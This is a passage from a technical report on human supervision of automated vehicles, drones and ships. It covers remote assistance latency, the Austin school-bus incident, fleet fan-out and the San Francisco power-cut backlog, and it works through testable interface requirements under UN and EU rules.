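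The three jobs need quite different equipment:

| Job | Video | Tolerable delay | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote driving | Continuous, smooth and wide enough to replace the windows and mirrors | Tenths of a second, and steady | Steering, brakes and power, with a speed limit and an automatic stop if the connection fails |
| Remote assistance | A live view and a short replay, both showing how old the images are | Seconds, provided the vehicle is safe while it waits | Approve, refuse, choose or draw a path, or report that the picture is unclear |
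| Remote monitoring | A summary of the fleet, with video on request | Seconds to minutes, but less for a crash alarm | Speak to passengers, send help or suspend the service |

Delay counts twice in remote driving. The picture is already old when the driver sees it, and the driver's command then takes time to reach the vehicle. This table gives the distance a car covers in those two delays together:

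| Speed | 150 ms each way | 300 ms each way | 500 ms each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 4.2 m | 8.3 m | 13.9 m |
| 16 km/h (10 mph) | 1.3 m | 2.7 m | 4.5 m |
| 3 km/h (2 mph) | 0.3 m | 0.5 m | 0.9 m |

The driver's reaction time adds to this. In one second, a vehicle travels almost 14 metres at 50 km/h, but less than a metre at 3 km/h. A low speed limit therefore helps remote driving more than a slightly faster network does. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2025), a standard for remote support of slow driverless vehicles on fixed routes, treats this distance error as a separate topic, alongside delay and how often information updates.

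Network delay matters much less in remote assistance. If an assistant needs ten seconds to study the scene and answer, an extra tenth of a second each way adds 2% to that time. However, the scene can change a lot in those ten seconds, so when the answer arrives, the vehicle has to check that it still fits the scene.

### What seven companies told a senator

In February 2026, the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* summarises their replies, most of which describe assistance rather than driving:

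| Company | What remote staff may do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (lorries) | Give information or advice | Not given |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest manoeuvres | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car, and drive it at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Not given |
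| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad (medians) |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | 333 ms at worst |

None of the seven companies would disclose how often staff intervene. Waymo argued in its letter that the raw number of requests means little because the car resolves most of them before anyone answers. The objection is fair, but Waymo could have given the share of trips on which a car had to wait for an answer, or on which the answer changed its plan. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% now, because its cars have become better at changing lanes. This shows a change in the kind of help the cars need, but not in how much they need.

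Tesla was the only company that described ordinary remote driving. Its staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and only after trying everything else, such as nudging the car a short distance. The software also checks connection quality before it accepts commands. Tesla argues that remote driving can move a badly placed car without waiting for a technician or the fire brigade. At 10 mph this seems sensible, as long as the operator can see what is close to the car, such as a child or a kerb.

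Markey's office worries most about delay. It cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established at what delay remote assistance becomes dangerous. It also criticises Waymo for employing about half its assistants in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. The extra 100 milliseconds of delay from the Philippines is a weak objection, since Waymo's assistants take seconds to answer. A stronger objection is that they may not know American traffic rules as well. The NTC adds that a regulator may be unable to investigate or punish people working in another country.

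The companies' main reassurance is that the vehicle stays in charge. In *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) writes that Aurora's lorries act on a suggestion only if they can do so safely, and that if nobody answers, they perform a safe manoeuvre such as leaving the motorway. The other companies made similar promises about bad advice. A case in Texas shows where such promises can fail.

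### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped for it, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with its stop arms still out.

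Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, one of them following the Waymo. The investigation is still open, so the reason for the agent's mistake is unknown. Markey's office wondered whether the agent lacked an American licence or saw outdated images. The agent's location makes the licence explanation less likely. A delay of a fraction of a second would hardly matter, because the bus was already stopped with its signals on.

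The companies' safeguard works for advice that the car can check, such as whether a path is free of obstacles. Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because its sensors could see a cyclist about to enter it. A car has much less basis for rejecting an answer about what a signal means. In Austin, the car sent the question because its software was unsure what the bus was doing, and seeing a clear road past the bus could not show the car that an answer was wrong.

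The car could still weigh the answer against its own evidence. Suppose its software puts the chance that the bus is loading at 90%, and agents answer this kind of question correctly 98% of the time. The chance that the bus is loading after a "No" is:

(0.9 × 0.02) ÷ (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.155

So even after a "No" from a very reliable agent, there is still nearly a one-in-six chance that children are boarding. If a second agent independently gives the same answer, the chance falls to about 0.4%. Two agents looking at the same blurred picture may make the same mistake, so the real reduction would be smaller. But asking a second agent takes a few seconds, and the car should be waiting anyway.

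### What the question screen must show

Waymo's software assigns each request to a remote agent who is certified for that kind of task. The exchange usually lasts seconds, and the agent then returns to a general pool rather than following a particular car. Unlike the process operators Bainbridge described, who came in early to learn the state of the plant, a remote agent has to understand a new street in the time it takes to read a question.

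The screen therefore has to supply the context that a driver would have gathered on the way there. For the school bus, it would need:

- The question, and what the car will do after each answer. "No: the car will pass the bus" makes the stakes clear, which "No" alone does not.
- A replay of the last several seconds. Flashing lights can be dark in a single frame, and a replay also shows whether the bus has just stopped.
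- A live view that shows the age of the image and warns the agent if it freezes.
- The local rule. The road in Austin had no barrier or median, so oncoming traffic had to stop too.
- What the car has detected, and how sure it is.
- A way to answer that the picture is unclear, after which the car keeps waiting or the request goes to a senior agent.

The car's assessment is the hardest item to place in the interface. Motional's cars send a proposed plan with each request, and Zoox's staff can see what the car intends to do. Checking a specific proposal is easier than answering an open question, but a proposal may encourage agents to agree without checking, as it did in some of the transparency experiments. For factual questions, the designer could hide the car's estimate until the agent has answered and then show any disagreement.

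The agents' answers also depend on how managers judge them. Waymo measures both correctness and handling time. An agent under pressure to be quick has less reason to watch a replay, so a designer might exempt questions about school buses, level crossings and emergency scenes from the time target.

Agents also do work that a yes-or-no screen can't support. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, an agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. To do this, the agent needed the car's exact location, a view all around it, and a way to make sure nobody was in front of it.

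### The unsettled vocabulary

Some tools are hard to classify as either assistance or driving. If a Waymo car has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo said in February 2026 that it had used this tool only in training and did not regard it as remote driving. A regulator could reasonably disagree, because the agent decides when the car moves and in which direction.

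UN drafters had still not settled the terms for remote functions in 2026. *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a proposal from WMG, an engineering department at the University of Warwick, counted 19 references to remote functions in the UN text on automated driving, which defined only remote termination. The drafters first planned to say in accompanying guidance that they had not agreed on definitions. A later proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would instead explain that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" mean the same thing.

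In October 2026, the UK asked the drafters to agree on four categories first and define them afterwards. GlobalAutoRegs lists these as remote termination (disabling the automated system), remote fleet management (observation only), remote assistance, and remote driving. The UK also suggested possible later requirements for what a vehicle does when the remote support it expects does not arrive. Under EU rules for fully automated vehicles, a "remote intervention operator" must not drive the vehicle, according to DGITM (2024), a directorate of the French transport ministry.

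If reporting rules do not define an intervention, one company can count every question sent to a remote operator while another counts only the answers that changed a car's path. The UN guidance gives no advice on reporting cases where a car needed remote help to get through a situation, so the new rules may not produce the comparable figures that Markey failed to get.

### How many machines can one person handle?

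The robotics researchers Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple estimate in 2003, which they called fan-out:

machines per operator = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it working well again. If each drone can fly alone for four minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one operator can attend to four others before the first needs help again, and so can manage five in all.

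This assumes that the machines take turns neatly. In practice, two may need help at once, or one may need help before the operator notices. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell therefore added waiting time to the formula in 2008:

machines per operator = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone waits an average of one minute for attention, the estimate falls from five drones to three. The interface causes some of this waiting. Having to search six screens to find the drone in trouble adds to the wait, even if the problem is quick to deal with.

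Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes a much larger fleet, with about 70 agents on duty at any time and 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or 43 vehicles per agent. If an average request takes 30 seconds, a fan-out of 43 requires a neglect time of at least 42 × 30 seconds, or 21 minutes. The agents could therefore handle nearly three requests per vehicle per hour, assuming no waiting and no breaks.

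Waymo's cars covered about four million miles a week, and 70 agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours in that time. That is one agent-hour for about every 340 miles, so the agents could handle one 30-second request every 2.8 miles. The real rate is probably far lower, because companies need spare staff and not every car is on the road at once. Staffing figures therefore set only a loose upper limit on how much help the cars need.

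Agents cannot work every second of a shift either. In an experiment that Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain published in 2007, 42 US Navy personnel redirected simulated missiles in flight while doing other tasks. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12. The results suggested that people do markedly worse when they are busy more than about 70% of the time. At that limit, 70 agents do as much work as 49 who are constantly busy.

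### When every car calls at once

Waymo does not publish its request rate, so this example uses assumed numbers. Suppose each of 3,000 vehicles makes one 30-second request an hour. That is 90,000 seconds of work per hour, which keeps 25 agents busy. With 70 on duty, a car almost never waits. If the request rate then rose sixfold, the work would need 150 agents.

A waiting car makes no new requests, which limits how far the shortage can grow. Seventy agents can answer 140 requests a minute, so each of the 3,000 cars gets an answer every 21.4 minutes on average. If a car drives for ten minutes between requests and the answer takes half a minute, it waits for the remaining 10.9 minutes. About 1,600 cars, more than half the fleet, are therefore stationary at any moment.

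| Situation | Agents needed to avoid a queue | Average wait with 70 agents |
|---|---|---|
| One request per hour of driving | 25 | Almost none |
| Three requests | 75 | About 1 minute |
| Six requests | 150 | About 11 minutes |
| Six requests, each taking a minute | 300 | About 32 minutes |

Halving the number of requests in the surge reduces the average wait from 11 minutes to about one. If agents take twice as long to answer each request, the original wait nearly triples. Software that resolves requests itself, or a screen that helps agents answer sooner, can therefore shorten waits as much as adding many staff.

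On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, and cars waited in the road for answers.

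*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that 829 Waymo cars were operating in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and that they stalled for more than two minutes 1,593 times. In 96% of these cases the car eventually drove on. Waymo later told KQED that its own crews or tow trucks had retrieved cars 62 times (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026).

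The average workload does not explain the backlog. Even if each of 7,000 crossings had produced a 30-second request, the resulting 58 hours of work would have occupied only about 16 agents over the roughly three and a half hours between the first fire call and Waymo's suspension of service. So the requests must have come in bunches, taken much longer than 30 seconds, or needed agents with a particular certificate. Cars may also have sent repeated requests. Waymo's testimony, as reported by The Voice of San Francisco, supports bunching, because the cars performed well at first and sent more and more requests towards evening. The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), which could have delayed requests before they reached an agent.

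Fan-out formulas deal badly with such events because they treat each machine's needs as separate, while a power cut changes the neglect time of every car in the area at once. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, so somebody had to free them in the right order. An agent who sees one car at a time cannot work out that order.

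A fleet interface for emergencies should therefore group the requests. One agent could decide how cars should treat a dark junction, and the software could apply the decision to every car approaching it. The software could also move a request to the front of the queue if the car is blocking an ambulance. Zoox monitors how busy its staff are and can limit demand by reducing the number of available robotaxis. Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they make fewer requests. This removes some of the load, but only for the kind of emergency that the engineers have already seen.

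Emergency services need a separate way to reach the company. During the power cut, San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Since July 2026, a California law has required companies to let emergency crews reach a person within 30 seconds. To meet that limit in a crisis, a company needs hotline staff who don't also handle the cars' requests.

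Suspending the service did not clear the streets quickly either. The largest number of incident reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. KQED reported another traffic breakdown on 4 July 2026. In *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Insurance Journal, 2025), Cummings said the power cut showed a need to regulate how companies use remote operation. A useful rule would require companies to demonstrate in advance that they can handle a surge, with a realistic number of cars and the staff who would be on duty.

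### Drone fleets

A drone operator usually watches the whole fleet instead of answering isolated questions. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested a headset display for this task that shows the city as a three-dimensional miniature. Small models of the drones move around the buildings, and colours show which walls the drones have inspected. A text panel lists each drone's status and alerts.

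Six experienced pilots supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones for seven minutes each. The drones inspected buildings by themselves, but the pilots had to deal with problems such as lost satellite positioning. The researchers froze the simulation three times per session and asked questions in the manner of SAGAT:

| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
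| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Reported workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Pilots' awareness of the drones fell sharply between 5 and 10 drones, while their awareness of the mission hardly changed. They seem to have kept track of the buildings but stopped following individual drones. With 15 drones, several pilots dealt only with alerts and left the rest to the software. One pilot described repeatedly going through a mental checklist.

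Total output still rose, from about 198 points with 5 drones to 382 with 10 and 482 with 15. The last five drones added 100 points, compared with 184 for the previous five. Some of that drop may be unrelated to the pilots, because the site had only 532 points and there was little left for the extra drones to do. The number of drones at which output per drone falls is therefore a poor guide here to how many a person can supervise safely. Most of the professionals thought five drones was realistic for actual flights.

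Xu and colleagues had no comparison group using ordinary screens, and six people are too few for firm quantitative conclusions. Their design process is more informative. An early version automatically zoomed in on a selected drone and followed it, which helped pilots take control faster but made them lose track of the fleet. The final version zooms more gently, marks the drone, and lets pilots manually control only one drone at a time while the others continue by themselves, return home or hold their position. Some pilots wanted to command drones in groups, such as all those working on one building.

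One person can direct many more vehicles by commanding them in groups. In a US military field exercise in 2021, one person directed a swarm of more than 100 ground robots and drones by assigning tactics to groups. Julie Adams and colleagues estimated from body sensors and other measures that the person's workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but the missions succeeded. The limit also depends on the job, even with the same aircraft, because a safety pilot responsible for every drone needs to know where each one is, while a commander who assigns a group to search a building does not.

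### Ships and shore control centres

Ships give a remote operator more time. Two vessels five nautical miles apart, heading towards each other at 15 knots each, will meet in ten minutes, so a satellite delay of half a second hardly matters. But a large ship may take several kilometres to stop, so an operator who notices a problem late cannot make up for it by reacting quickly.

A shore control centre is an office from which staff monitor ships and can take over their navigation. MUNIN, a European research project on crewless cargo ships that ended in 2015, planned for one operator to monitor about six ships, with a captain and an engineer available for difficult cases. This looks feasible on the open sea. If each ship needs five minutes of attention every half hour, the fan-out is also six. In a busy strait or a harbour approach, a ship may need constant attention, which reduces the fan-out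 to one. The centre therefore has to schedule arrivals so that its ships do not all reach port together, and it needs extra staff for fog or storms, which can affect many ships at once.

Officers on a ship's bridge can feel the ship roll, hear the engine and notice when the ship responds sluggishly to the rudder. Operators ashore lose these cues unless the interface replaces them. A display could show the roll angle, the vibration, and the difference between the turn the operator ordered and the turn the ship is making. That difference would reveal a strong current or a damaged rudder, so the operator would not have to guess which ship to check.

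A shore operator who takes over a ship also starts with less knowledge than a bridge officer would have. When one officer relieves another on board, they discuss the traffic and the new officer's eyes adjust to the dark before the handover. A shore operator who opens an alert from one of several ships needs an equivalent briefing on one screen, covering nearby vessels, the planned course, what the software has already tried and how much time remains before the ship must turn. The ship also needs a fallback in case the connection fails. Stopping is not always safe, because a drifting ship can run aground, so the right fallback depends on the depth, the weather and the traffic.

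The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has been writing a code for autonomous ships. Its committees agreed that each ship must have a human master, who may be ashore. In 2025, the IMO planned to adopt a voluntary code in May 2026 and a mandatory one by July 2030, which would take effect in January 2032. In late 2026, therefore, no binding international code sets out what a shore control centre must show its operators, and owners depend on the approval of individual countries.

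## Writing and testing interface requirements

An authority that has to approve a shore control centre or a driverless lorry needs requirements it can check. "The operator shall have good situation awareness" can't be tested because it doesn't specify a situation, measure or limit. A testable requirement states what the operator must find out or do, how soon, and how often they may get it wrong. To write one, designers have to analyse the operator's job before anyone designs a screen.

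### From a function to a requirement

The nuclear industry has one of the most thorough procedures for writing and testing interface requirements. Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission use NUREG-0711, the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*, to judge how a company designed its control room. Its third edition (2012) covers twelve elements, from the lessons of earlier plants to monitoring after start-up. It mostly concerns the designer's process, and a companion guide covers the displays themselves.

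The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) is more useful for finding out what operators need. It comes from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, and provides questions for interviewing experienced operators. The questions are grouped under themes such as observability, predictability, directability and directing attention, the first three of which are also the basis of coactive design. The guide's sample requirements are general, so the designer has to supply the numerical values.

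A yard truck, which moves trailers between parking bays and loading docks, is a simple case to work through. In this invented example, software drives the truck at up to 15 km/h while a driver in the cab supervises. The owner later wants to remove the driver and have an assistant in an office help eight trucks. The process has seven steps:

1. Analyse the functions. The truck must find the right trailer, couple to it, choose a route, keep clear of people and reverse into a dock.
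2. Allocate each function. At first the software steers and brakes, and the driver watches for people it has missed.
3. Analyse the operator's tasks. To catch a missed pedestrian, the driver has to see the person, realise that the truck is not slowing, and brake.
4. State what information and controls each task needs, and how soon.
5. Build a prototype, which can be a cardboard panel or a simulator, and change it while changes are cheap.
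6. Test the finished design with people who do the job.
7. Monitor it in service, and go back to the earlier steps when the yard, the staff or the software changes.

Interviews help most with the third step. A yard driver might mention that people cut between the trailers near dock 4 when the shift changes. A remote assistant would then need to see into those gaps before approving a move there. A designer working from a site plan could easily miss this requirement.

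The time limits in the fourth step come from physics where possible. For actions that matter to safety, nuclear designers compare the time available with the time the operator needs. Suppose that a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of the truck. At 15 km/h (4.17 metres per second), braking at 3 metres per second squared takes 2.9 metres. Air brakes take about half a second to act, which uses another 2.1 metres. The driver therefore has:

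(15 − 2.9 − 2.1) ÷ 4.17 = 2.4 seconds

A limit of 2 seconds leaves a small margin. At 20 km/h the driver would have only 1.3 seconds, so the interface requirement should include the speed limit. If the owner raises the speed limit to save time, the test results no longer apply.

### The truck with a driver in the cab

| Need | Measure | Pass limit |
|---|---|---|
| Know whether the software is steering and braking | Drivers answer a question at a random moment, with the display visible | 95% correct within 2 s |
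| Keep watching the truck's path | Test drivers look away on purpose | Warning within 2 s and braking within 4 s, in 100 of 100 trials |
| Brake for a person the software has missed | A dummy appears 15 m ahead, and the software ignores it | 95% of drivers start braking within 2 s |
| Override the software | Test drivers press the brake while the software commands full power | Standstill within 5.5 m, in 100 of 100 trials |

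The tests in the second and fourth rows mainly test the machine, so a few drivers can repeat them as often as they like. The tests in the first and third rows need more drivers, because people vary and the dummy can surprise each driver only once.

NUREG-0711 describes several sources for pass limits, including engineering analysis, comparison with an existing system and expert judgement. In this table, the 2 seconds come from analysis. The 95% is a judgement and the weakest number in the table, because a design could pass even if one driver in 20 hit the dummy. The owner could replace it with a comparison, for instance by measuring how often drivers hit the dummy when they drive the truck by hand.

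### The truck with a remote assistant

Now the truck stops when it needs help, sends the assistant a proposed path, and waits.

| Need | Measure | Pass limit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know what the truck will do after each possible answer | Assistants who have just opened a request say what will follow | 99% correct within 10 s | Accuracy tightens, time loosens |
| Know how old the picture is | Engineers delay the video on purpose | Age shown, and approval blocked beyond 1 s, in 100 of 100 trials | New |
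| Reject an unsafe path | Assistants judge recorded scenes, some with a person or obstacle in the way | 99% of unsafe paths refused or passed to a supervisor | New |
| Stop the truck | Assistants press "stop", or engineers cut the connection | Standstill within 8 m, in 100 of 100 trials | Must now also work without a connection |

The last limit allows more metres than the driver's because the command has to cross a network and the truck needs half a second to detect a lost connection.

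The driver no longer has to watch the truck's path continuously or brake within 2 seconds. The pedestrian is still there, so the braking duty has passed to the truck, whose sensors and brakes must now deal with the dummy without the driver's help. An owner who deletes a requirement on the operator should be able to identify the machine requirement that replaces it.

The accuracy requirement is stricter because one assistant makes so many decisions. Eight trucks that each send three requests an hour produce 384 requests in a 16-hour day. If one proposed path in 200 is unsafe, the assistant sees about two unsafe paths a day. An assistant who approves 5% of them lets one through about every ten days, and one who approves 1% lets one through about every 52 days. Even that is too often if the truck follows the path without checking it, so the truck also needs to check for obstacles itself.

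### Requirements for systems that change themselves

The tables are based on a fixed division of work, but self-adaptive systems change their own behaviour while running. A common design repeats four steps: monitor the situation, analyse it, plan a change and carry it out. A person can take part in any of them. An assistant might tell the truck that a dock is closed (monitoring), approve a detour (planning) or send a colleague to move a pallet (carrying out).

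Requirements for such a system have to specify what it may change. RELAX, a requirements language that Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues proposed in 2009, separates requirements that must always hold from those the system may relax when conditions are poor. The second kind use wording such as "as early as possible". On a busy afternoon, the yard truck could relax the requirement that the assistant sees a request within 10 seconds, but it should never relax the requirement that blocks approval of an old picture.

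The system also has to decide when to involve a person. Cámara, Moreno and Garlan (2015), in *Reasoning about human participation in self-adaptive systems*, put the operator's opportunity, willingness and capability into a mathematical model, the same three factors that Gil and colleagues use. Suppose an assistant is free for 90% of requests, responds to 95% of those and gets 98% right. If these chances are independent, asking for help works with probability:

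0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.84

If the truck's own detour works 75% of the time, the truck should ask the assistant. At the end of a shift, when the assistant is free for only 60% of requests, the figure falls to 0.56, and the truck should try the detour first.

The estimates could be wrong. Under the rule, trucks would also handle a blocked lane alone at some times of day and request help at others, and assistants may mistake the change for a fault unless the screen shows the reason. The interface designer should also keep safety questions out of the calculation, since a truck should not guess about a pedestrian because the office is busy.

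### UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26

The law that applies to the yard truck depends partly on where it drives. If it also uses public roads, its maker will normally need approval for it as a road vehicle. The UN's vehicle forum adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules cover cars, buses and lorries, including vehicles that need no fallback user.

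The forum adopted two texts because two treaties divide the world's car markets. Countries that apply Regulation 185 recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) 26 has the same technical content but doesn't directly bind any country. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in the GTR treaty should begin adopting a GTR into its own law, in whole or in part, and give written reasons if it decides it can't.

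Regulation 185 can't be in force before the end of January 2027. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gives an expected start date for the rules about a month away, which is too early for Regulation 185.

Both texts distinguish systems that rely on a fallback user from systems that don't. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, says that a system that relies on a fallback user must verify that the user is ready before transferring control. If the user is missing or does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the new rules' term for a minimal risk condition.

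GlobalAutoRegs, a site that summarises UN working papers, shows how the details are developing. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC proposed a set of changes to the clauses on users:

| Question | Adopted text | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| When does a handover that the system starts begin? | Not clearly defined | An early notice to get ready does not count as the start |
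| When is the user ready to drive? | Touching the wheel and looking at the area relevant to driving | In a position to use the controls, looking at several relevant areas if needed, and responding appropriately |
| What must the user be told during the handover? | No equivalent rule | A visual signal plus sound or vibration until the handover ends, growing stronger if the user does not respond |
| How does control pass to the user? | No set method | The system reduces its control gradually, and may increase it again if the vehicle becomes unsafe |
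| What happens to films and games? | No equivalent rule | The vehicle suspends those that it allowed only because the system was driving |

Regulation 157 has fixed rules for several of these points, including the ten-second wait and the suspension of entertainment. The newer regulation covers far more vehicles but specifies less about how to design a handover.

The gradual transfer is the most debatable proposal. It would avoid a sudden jerk and protect a driver who steers badly in the first second. Regulation 157 already allows a limited version, in which a corrective steering function gradually reduces its control after the main system has switched off. The proposal goes further by letting the system increase its control again. The display would have to show when the system does this, or the driver may steer against it without knowing why the wheel resists.

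Another clause requires that, while the system drives, the user receives enough information to take over. According to GlobalAutoRegs, ETSC, the Netherlands and the UK proposed guidance in spring 2026 explaining that this information must be continuous, for example through ambient lighting, symbols or a change in the dashboard's colour. These signals can show whether the system or the user is driving, but not surrounding traffic such as a lorry alongside, so they provide only a small part of what a person needs to take over. The complete guidance document was due for adoption in March 2027.

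### Safety cases instead of fixed tests

Japan's representative said when presenting the drafts in March 2026 that they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The manufacturer chooses the claims and evidence, and an assessor looks for weaknesses.

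For the yard truck, one claim would be that assistants reject unsafe paths, and the evidence would be the trial with recorded scenes. The argument would also rest on the assumption that assistants are as careful in everyday work as they were in the trial. A fixed test depends on the same assumption, but nobody has to write it down.

Safety cases suit interfaces because designs differ so much. A rule that specified a sound and a symbol would not help an assistant responsible for eight trucks. However, two manufacturers can present evidence of very different quality for the same claim. Under draft guidance reported by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers would explain how they interpret the main benchmark, which requires a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The guidance does not treat any one approach as better, so a buyer could not compare two approved systems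 on that basis.

Some requirements in Regulation 185 have no specific assessment, and some assessments correspond to no requirement, according to a UK paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. Another UK paper lists the information given to users among the subjects whose assessment is unclear. The drafters can fix this, and a working group was due to start on the next phase in December 2026. Until they do, assessors have to decide how to check some of the clauses that matter most to the operator.

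### The Machinery Regulation

If the truck never leaves a private yard in the EU and has no approval as a road vehicle, it will normally count as machinery. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027, has a specific rule for autonomous mobile machines. Where relevant, such a machine needs a supervisory function through which a person receives information from a distance. The rule specifies what that function must do:

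- It must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning.
- It must alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations that need intervention, including ones about to happen.
- It may let the supervisor only start or stop the machine, or move it to a safe position and state. Even this is allowed only when the supervisor can see the machine's surroundings, directly or through a camera, and its protective devices are working.
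- If the function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate.

The last point makes the truck's response to a lost connection a legal requirement. The third is harder to reconcile with the example, because an assistant who approves a detour does more than start, stop or move the truck to safety. A manufacturer could argue that the truck chooses the path and the approval merely starts it again, but that argument looks weaker if the assistant draws the path. The manufacturer should resolve this question before building the screen.

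The rule also sets no limit on how many machines one person may supervise. A complete and accurate view of eight trucks is hard to maintain if the supervisor must know where each one is at any moment, since the drone pilots in FleetScape quickly lost track of individual aircraft. The requirement is much easier to meet if the view only has to be available on request.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

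The EU's AI Act (2024) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14, the overseer must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

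Article 14 of the EU AI Act has little direct effect on cars. The Act leaves road vehicles, aircraft, trains and ships' equipment largely to their own safety laws, and only requires the Commission to take Article 14 into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Article 14 applies to some AI safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water, so it could cover software in a power station's control system.

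As adopted in 2024, the Act was to apply from August 2026 to listed high-risk uses such as these, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as machines. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Under the same deal, the Machinery Regulation would govern AI in machines, and the Commission could add AI requirements to it. The yard truck's designer should therefore start with the supervisory function and treat Article 14 as a guide to requirements that may follow.

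Article 14 is a reasonable checklist, but it lacks the detail a specification needs. Awareness of automation bias is a particularly weak safeguard, because Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevented the bias. A designer could also satisfy the wording on awareness with a paragraph in the manual. European standards are supposed to supply the missing detail, and their late arrival was one reason for the postponement.

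### Can anyone measure effective oversight?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 policies and argues that people cannot do what such policies expect of them. The policies can then make a flawed system look acceptable and shift the blame to the person overseeing it. Green proposes that agencies produce evidence that oversight works before they rely on it. The paper concerns software used to make decisions about people, such as risk scores in courts, where the right answer is often disputed. In a truck yard, it is usually clear afterwards whether a vehicle's path was blocked, so this evidence is easier to collect.

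Oversight is effective to the extent that outcomes are better with the operator than without. Counting interventions does not measure this. Suppose 5 of 1,000 proposed paths are unsafe. One assistant refuses 24 paths, including 4 of the unsafe ones. Another refuses 24 at random, and so catches on average about one unsafe path per 8,000 proposals. Both have 24 refusals on record. To tell them apart, the owner must know which paths were unsafe, which requires test scenes with known answers or a careful review of a sample.

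*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change what happens, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An interface can provide the power and the information, and it can make self-control easier by limiting fatigue and overload. The overseer's intentions depend on management, for instance on whether it rewards short handling times. A test of the screen alone would miss the effect of management, so the owner should run at least part of the trial under the targets that assistants will have in practice.

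Regulators can measure how effective oversight is for a defined task with known right answers and realistic conditions, but they can't certify that a person or a screen will make oversight effective in general.

### Which people, and how many?

Designers make poor test subjects because they know what every symbol means. For the final validation, NUREG-0711 excludes members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations, and crews picked for their skill. According to GlobalAutoRegs, draft guidance for Regulation 185 similarly recommends that test users reflect the range of people expected to use the system and not be only engineers.

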